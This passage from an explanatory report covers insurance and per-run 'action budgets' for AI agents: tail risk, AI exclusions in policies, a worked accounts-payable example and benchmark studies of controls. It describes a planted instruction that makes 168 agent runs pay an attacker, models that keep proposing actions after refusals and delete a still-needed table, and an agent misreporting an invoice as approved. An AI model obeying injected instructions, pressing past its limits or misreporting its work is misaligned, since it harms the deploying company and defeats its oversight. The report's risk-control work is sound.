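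### The reply that real losses are bounded

One objection is that real losses are bounded. A company can't lose more than the most it could owe, and an insurance policy has a limit. Any bounded loss has a finite average, so pooling can't make members worse off at every amount.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) answer in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* that companies can still have reason not to pool bounded losses if the bounds are high enough. If no loss can exceed $50 million, pooling raises each of the two companies' chance of paying more than $10 million from 10% to 11.5%, as before, but reduces its chance of paying more than $40 million from 2.5% to about 0.1%. A company should therefore join the pool if it could survive a loss of $40 million, but not if it would fail after losing $10 million.

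The bound therefore has to be low compared with what the members can afford together. One maximum loss costs each member at least $25 million in a pool of two but only about $50,000 in a pool of 1,000, where sharing works in the usual way. This is another reason for an action cap. The accounts-payable agents' losses already have a finite average because their tail index is 1.5, but with a $50,000 cap, sharing a reserve among many runs would work even if the true index were below 1.

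A purely theoretical bound on losses gives little protection. Chen and colleagues list estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for the tail index of losses from nuclear accidents, and they warn that results often depend heavily on where and how the analyst truncates such a distribution. The Price-Anderson Act sets firm limits on what the private layers pay, so private insurers can cover part of a risk they couldn't cover in full.

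In the market that Chen and colleagues model, holders of losses with an infinite average won't share them with one another, but everyone can gain if the holders transfer some of these losses to outsiders who have no such losses and can tolerate more risk. This is an argument for catastrophe bonds and state backstops.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a mutual insurer that the leading AI developers would own and use to cover each other's catastrophic losses. There are only a few of these developers, and their worst losses could exceed what they could pay together. If those losses had an infinite average and the mutual's payouts had no limit, joining could make each member more likely to fail. A low limit on payouts, with the state covering losses above it, would largely avoid this problem. The main argument for the mutual is that its members would inspect one another, as the owners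 of US nuclear plants do.

### How insurers treat AI agents now

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the most detailed account of this market, but some of its contributors have a commercial interest in its conclusions. Three authors, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. The paper recommends that insurers reward customers for meeting such standards. Other contributors work for insurers, brokers and AI developers. The section that compares standards discloses the company's interest and lists AIUC-1's disadvantages. The paper's descriptions of existing policies are more reliable than its forecast that large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030.

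As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that do not mention AI, which insurers call *silent coverage*. These policies may cover an agent's mistakes even though the insurer did not charge for that risk. For example, Henderson and colleagues list fraudulent transfers of funds among the losses that cyber policies cover, so such a policy might pay if a fraudster misled the accounts-payable agent. Whether it paid could depend on wording written without agents in mind.

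Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings. The standard definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses. It doesn't distinguish a program that drafts a letter from an agent that sends a payment, though their risks are very different.

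The exclusions continued to spread in the autumn. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that they were appearing in both general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked their cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions and notes that AI now drafts marketing materials and screens job applicants. So an exclusion for any loss connected with AI could reach far beyond agents.

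Policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. The article describes the market as split, with no clear standard.

Some insurers now cover AI explicitly. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes British insurers adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies while US insurers concentrate on exclusions. McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that the British insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, following its competitor Beazley. Separate AI policies are also becoming more common, but Snape (2026) found in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that much of the risk still falls across several older types of policy. An insurer would have to search all of those policies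 to find its total exposure to one AI model.

The separate policies have limits of up to $50 million. That would cover the accounts-payable agents' $8.4 million attack if the policy counted it as one loss and didn't exclude it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the largest users of agents will need ten to a hundred times as much cover. But if one event exhausted 1,000 policies with $50 million limits, it could cost insurers $50 billion, and the paper expects private cover to disappear above that level. Low limits and exclusions protect insurers from a correlation they can't yet measure, but leave the largest losses with customers.

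Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. It also discloses uncapped promises to compensate others and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. A company that expects its model provider to pay for a shared failure is therefore relying on a firm that may face claims from all its customers at once and may not have enough insurance to pay them.

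One new product resembles an action budget with insurance attached. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful tool calls before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would have a financial reason to judge each action accurately, since it would pay for the harmful ones it let through. But it has just raised $10 million, a fifth of the limit on the largest standalone AI policies, so it would have to keep its limits low or pass most of the risk to reinsurers.

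## Setting a per-run allowance from start to finish

A company can set an action budget by combining methods from insurance, statistics and security engineering. This combination is not an established standard, and no study has tested the whole sequence on a working agent. Mohammadi warns that a business's tolerance for loss does not directly define a budget in charges, so most of the work is converting that tolerance into a budget.

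### Tolerance and caps

Suppose the company with the accounts-payable agents could absorb a loss of $200,000 from one run and $1 million in one day. It wants at most a 1% chance per year that any run loses more than $200,000. With 73,000 runs a year, each run can have at most a 1 in 7.3 million chance of losing more than that.

Before setting charges, the company limits what a single action can do. Its bank refuses agent payments above $50,000, and backups keep the loss from a deletion below that. No cap can limit the harm from a leaked secret, so the agents can't read confidential files and can email outsiders only by filling in a template. A person handles larger payments and all other messages to outsiders.

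The company also needs a tail index. A year of its own loss data is consistent with any value from 1.1 to 2.2, so it assumes 1.1, the most pessimistic. With the cap, the average loss is then $4.24 per action, or about $85,000 a day.

### The run allowance

If losses were independent, a run budget of $100,000 would meet the yearly target. That is two maximum losses. But the agent chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones, so the company prefers a method that doesn't assume independence. It uses the exponential charge with γ at 1/10,000, which requires only that each charge be correct given the history of the run:

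allowance = tolerance − (1/γ) × ln(1/p) = $200,000 − $10,000 × ln(7,300,000) = about $42,000

The other $158,000 is a margin for losses that exceed their charges. A routine action has a charge of $31, so a run of 100 routine actions uses about $3,100, or 7% of the allowance. The rest of the allowance is for riskier actions.

### Charges for dangerous combinations

The most dangerous combination for this agent is a change to a supplier's bank details followed by a payment. Suppose 1% of new accounts, and of accounts whose details changed in the past 30 days, belong to fraudsters. A payment to a new or recently changed account then has a charge of $65 for $5,000, $619 for $20,000 and $9,060 for $50,000. Alongside its routine work, the agent can make at most four $50,000 payments in a run, each to a different account of this kind.

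Payments to the same account are either all safe or all lost, so their charges depend on the total paid to that account. A second $50,000 payment to the same changed account has a charge of about $44,900, more than the whole allowance. The ledger has to keep each account's total between runs.

The 1% figure is a guess until the company has checked enough changed accounts. At 5%, the charge for a $50,000 payment would be $21,200, and a run could make only one such payment.

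### The daily budget and a shared trigger

If mistakes were unrelated, the agents would lose more than about $320,000 in a single day in only 1% of years. That leaves $680,000 of the daily tolerance for losses with a shared cause. Together, the company's agents may pay at most $500,000 a day to new or recently changed accounts, and each payment counts in full toward that limit.

It then tests the rules against the planted instruction that makes 168 runs each send $50,000 to an attacker. Without the rules, the loss would be $8.4 million. If the attacker uses one new account, the program allows the first payment and refuses the rest, because the charge for a second is too high. An attacker with ten or more accounts gets $500,000.

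In a second test, a faulty update makes every run pay ten $2,000 invoices twice, for a total of $4 million. None of the rules stops these payments, because the accounts are old and the amounts are small. The company can't ban repeated payments, since rent looks the same every month. Instead, it limits payments that match an earlier one to $100,000 a day, and a person has to approve any beyond that. With this limit, the worst day it has planned for costs $920,000.

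The finished rules are:

| Action | Charge | Cap | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an established account | $31 | $50,000 per payment | Above the cap |
| Pay a new or recently changed account | $65 to $9,060 for the first payment, then rising with the account's total | $50,000 per payment; $500,000 a day for all agents | When the run's allowance or the daily limit is used up |
| Repeat a payment | As above, depending on the account | $50,000 per payment; $100,000 a day for all agents | When the daily limit is used up |
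| Change a supplier's bank details | $31, and the account counts as changed for 30 days | Later payments carry the limit | Second change within 30 days |
| Delete a record | $31 | $50,000, through backups | No recent backup |
| Send a standard notice | $31 | Fixed template | Any added text |
| Send confidential information | No finite charge | None possible | Always |

### Which assumption matters most

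The next table changes one assumption at a time. The middle column assumes independent losses, and the last column shows how much of the $42,000 allowance routine work would need.

| Assumption changed | Loss that any run has a 1% chance of exceeding in a year | Charges for 100 routine actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $3,100 |
| Tail index of 1.5 | $81,000 | $940 |
| Tail index of 0.74 | $120,000 | $10,300 |
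| Mistakes twice as common | $106,000 | $6,200 |
| Twice as many runs | $101,000 | $3,100 |
| Action cap of $100,000 | $200,000 | $148,000 |
| No action cap | $214 million | Infinite |

The action cap matters most by a wide margin. If the company doubled it without changing anything else, the program would stop the agent after 28 routine actions. Conveniently, the cap is the only number in the table that the company can set itself. For losses across all the agents, the daily limit on new accounts matters most, since it accounts for the difference between $500,000 and $8.4 million.

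### What the budget costs in lost work

Suppose these rules send 40 payments a day to human reviewers at $220 per review, for a total of $8,800 a day. If the tail index is 1.1, limiting payments to $50,000 reduces average losses by about $135,000 a day, far more than the reviews cost. If the index is 1.5, the limit saves only $5,700 a day, which is less than the reviews cost, so the company is paying the difference to avoid rare disasters.

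In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, the value of controls depended on how much weight extreme losses received. Adding controls lowered the share of runs that were worth more than they cost from 100% to 92% when extreme losses received no weight, but raised it from 52% to 68% when each dollar of expected shortfall counted as a dollar of cost.

The company can replay past runs through the program to estimate how many legitimate actions the program would block. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses past runs to set the allowance itself. Its security system groups similar tasks and records how many tool calls, data-changing or outward-facing calls, and tokens each harmless run used. It then sets a threshold for each quantity at the 95th percentile. When a run would exceed a threshold, the system prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half.

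On DTap, a security benchmark with simulated workplaces, this system cut successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed barely changed (80.4% compared with 80.7%). Most of the protection came from other parts of the system, such as rules it extracts from the user's request. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, those rules cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%, a list of permitted tools cut them to 5.9%, and the thresholds cut them to 1.4%. Task completion also fell from 70% to 63% with the thresholds, but the test was too small to rule out chance.

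A threshold of this kind describes what is normal rather than what the company can afford, and it works well as an early warning below the $42,000 allowance. If normal runs needed more than $42,000, the company would have to lower its caps or split its tasks, because raising the allowance would break the yearly target. Du and colleagues acknowledge that some applications also need limits that are not additive, or that depend on several tools together.

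### How much authority a budget releases

Chen measures the trade-off between safety and lost work with a curve called the Authority Frontier. For each budget size, the curve shows the share of the agent's chargeable requests that the program allows. In most of the tests, requests count for more if they belong to a more consequential class or involve more money.

Chen drew the curve for four environments. The first uses 360 recorded runs in which three models tried to clean up a database. The second is a simulator with five customer-service cases, mostly about refunds. The other two use recordings of GPT-4o working as a retail agent and an airline agent, with 30 runs each. Chen replayed the same proposals at every budget, so any difference came from the budget and not from the model.

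| Environment | Average charges if the program allows everything | Budget that releases half the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 520 | 289 |
| Retail | 400 | 576 |
| Airline | 1,032 | 1,014 |
| Database | 9,602 | 6,457 |

The budgets in the last column differ by a factor of 22. Chen attributes this to how hard the most serious actions in each environment are to undo. Much of the difference reflects the scale of the charges, which also depends on Chen's loss models. The budgets range only from 0.56 to 1.44 times the average charges. A company therefore can't copy a budget from another task, even if the same program enforces it.

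In the refund simulator, a budget of 700 released 77% of the authority, with an average loss of $147. A fixed limit on each action released a similar 75% but lost $287. The simulator counts the cost of refusing legitimate requests, but losses were still lowest, at $13, with a budget that released only 20%. The penalty for refusals was evidently too small to reflect the value of the lost work, so a company that chose its budget by minimizing the simulated loss would end up with an agent that did very little.

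On the database curve, a 4% increase in the budget removed nearly all the protection. With a budget of 6,250, no run deleted a table, and the average loss was $227. When the budget was 6,500, 53% of runs deleted a table, and the average loss rose to $947, about the same as with no control. Similarly, raising the accounts-payable agent's allowance by 7%, to $45,000, would let a later run send a second $50,000 to the same changed account.

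Replaying old proposals can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, but Chen's live test of three models can. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out old rows. With a budget of 500, the models proposed these average numbers of further chargeable actions after the first refusal:

| Model | Removing the table | Clearing the rows |
|---|---|---|
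| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |

A budget of 6,500 was enough to remove the table. Both GPT models did so in all five runs, and DeepSeek did so in two. Five runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that a budget can look safe only because the current model doesn't use all of it. The company should therefore repeat the live test whenever it changes models.

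### Harms that are not money

An agent can also expose private data, interrupt a service or injure someone. Mohammadi suggests a separate charge for each kind of harm when no common unit exists. Srivastava rules out pricing nonfinancial harms to add them to financial ones. Under Srivastava's method, a company can measure an outage in hours or a leak by the number of people affected, but it can't accept a forbidden harm in exchange for a business benefit.

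The main argument for separate budgets is that a single budget lets the agent trade one harm for another. Suppose the company valued each leaked customer record at $200 and counted leaks against the same $42,000 allowance as payments. After its routine work, an agent could leak 194 records without exceeding its budget, and few customers would accept its care with invoices as a justification.

The company still has to compare harms when it decides where to spend money on prevention. The rule Xu and colleagues use to decide when to interrupt an agent works only if every harm has a dollar value. An insurer also needs dollar values to set a premium. Even separate budgets require some comparison, since someone who sets limits of $42,000, ten records and one hour of outage has judged how serious each is.

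Having several budgets also raises the chance that the agent will breach at least one. If the company has three, each with a 1% chance of a breach per year, that chance can be as high as 3%. To keep it at 1%, the company could limit each budget's chance to a third of 1%, which would lower the payment allowance from $42,000 to $31,000.

A reasonable compromise is to enforce separate limits while the agent is running and use dollar estimates to decide what to insure and which controls to buy. For physical safety, the charge can be the probability of an injury, which doesn't require putting a dollar value on the injury. The evidence for this approach is thin. Mohammadi did not test separate charges, and Du and colleagues separately tracked tool calls and tokens, which are not harms.

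### When no loss distribution is defensible

A company with a new kind of agent may have no records from which to estimate a tail index. Srivastava recommends that it report stress scenarios and bounds instead of inventing a tail figure. A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event, lists its assumptions and estimates the loss. It needs no probability because it tests whether the company could withstand the event if it happened. Srivastava requires at least one for every severe or irreversible harm and for any system that can act at scale. If there is none, the company's ability to bear the loss is "unresolved" and should not be read as safe.

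The accounts-payable agents could follow a planted instruction throughout a three-day weekend before anyone notices. The $500,000 limit on new accounts resets each day, so the loss could reach $1.5 million. If the company couldn't survive that, it should apply one $500,000 limit to the whole weekend. It doesn't need to know how often such attacks happen to decide this.

The program can also set the run allowance without probabilities by using worst-case charges. With a tolerance of $200,000, the agent could make four payments of $50,000 or forty of $5,000, far less than the exponential charge would allow.

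A company can use tests to loosen the limit gradually. If an agent completes 299 independent trials without a costly mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If losses are capped at $5,000 per action, the average loss is then at most $50 per action, or $5,000 for a run of 100 actions, however losses are distributed below the cap. Ten such runs a day would lose at most $50,000 on average. The bound applies only if the trials resemble the agent's real work.

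Srivastava illustrates the approach with an invented refund agent and sets the highest acceptable failure rate at 10% before testing. When none of 25 attempts to force an excessive refund succeeds, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, so it remains unresolved whether the control works. With a new control, none of 60 attempts succeeds. The bound is then 6%, and the company can start a 30-day pilot with 5% of its customer requests. The example shows how the rules work, but nobody has tested whether they lead to better decisions.

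### Updating from experience

Once the agents are running, the company can replace some of its guesses with data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests starting with the usual rate of harm in the field and refining it as incidents accumulate. But a lucky period can make the agents look safer than they are. If a serious error occurs once every 50 days on average, the agents still have a 37% chance of going 50 days without one.

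The company can reduce this danger by giving its starting estimate a fixed weight. Suppose it treats the estimate of one serious error every 50 days as if it came from 200 days of records with four errors. Its new estimate is

errors per day = (4 + new errors) / (200 + new days).

After 50 quiet days, the estimate falls only to one error every 62.5 days, which would justify lowering the charges by about a fifth.

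Near misses should count as errors in this formula. Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that managers tend to treat near misses as successes and therefore feel safer after them. If the agents had one near miss during those 50 days, the estimate would stay at one error every 50 days, and the charges would not fall.

When an error causes no loss, the reason also matters. If an agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account and an honest recipient returns it, the company was lucky and should still record a $40,000 error. If the bank blocks a mistaken $400,000 payment, the agent made a serious error but the cap worked, so the company should raise its estimate of how often the agent fails without lowering its confidence in the cap. When near misses keep happening in the same way, Srivastava's method calls for fixing the cause and testing again, not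 just adjusting a number.

Some errors do not appear in the payment records. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) counts the false beliefs an agent forms or reports, separately from its wrong actions, and uses both counts to decide when a person should take over. If an agent wrongly reports an invoice as approved, that is an incident even if nobody pays the invoice. The paper's model assumes that a supervisor learns of incidents promptly, but supervisors often learn of payment errors late.

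The logs also can't show what would have happened if a refused payment had gone through. *agent-risk* (2026) therefore estimates a range of risks consistent with the records when a company changes its agent or the controls around it. If the program refused 40 payments last month and nobody investigated them, anywhere from none to all 40 could have been fraudulent. Checking a random sample would narrow the range and show whether the charges were too high.

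If the company checks the data every day and lowers the charges the first time the record looks good enough, it will eventually lower them because of chance alone. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure, and this bound remains valid however often someone checks it. A simpler safeguard is to raise charges as soon as a near miss occurs but lower them only on review dates fixed in advance.

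Test results with no successes in single attempts can also hide the risk from repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes this point about tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-stage task. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it loses only one attempt each time it fails. Even for a single-stage task, 299 trials without a success are consistent with a success rate of almost 1%, and at 1% the agent would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts.

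The company should also compare its charges with what it finally recovers. Mohammadi recommends using settlement receipts, because they show how much money came back after a cancellation or refund. If the charges assumed that suppliers would return 75% of mistaken payments and the receipts show 50%, the average loss is twice what the company assumed. When the company installs a new model, it should discard evidence that depends on the old model's behavior, but it can keep what it has learned about the bank's payment limit and the suppliers' refunds.
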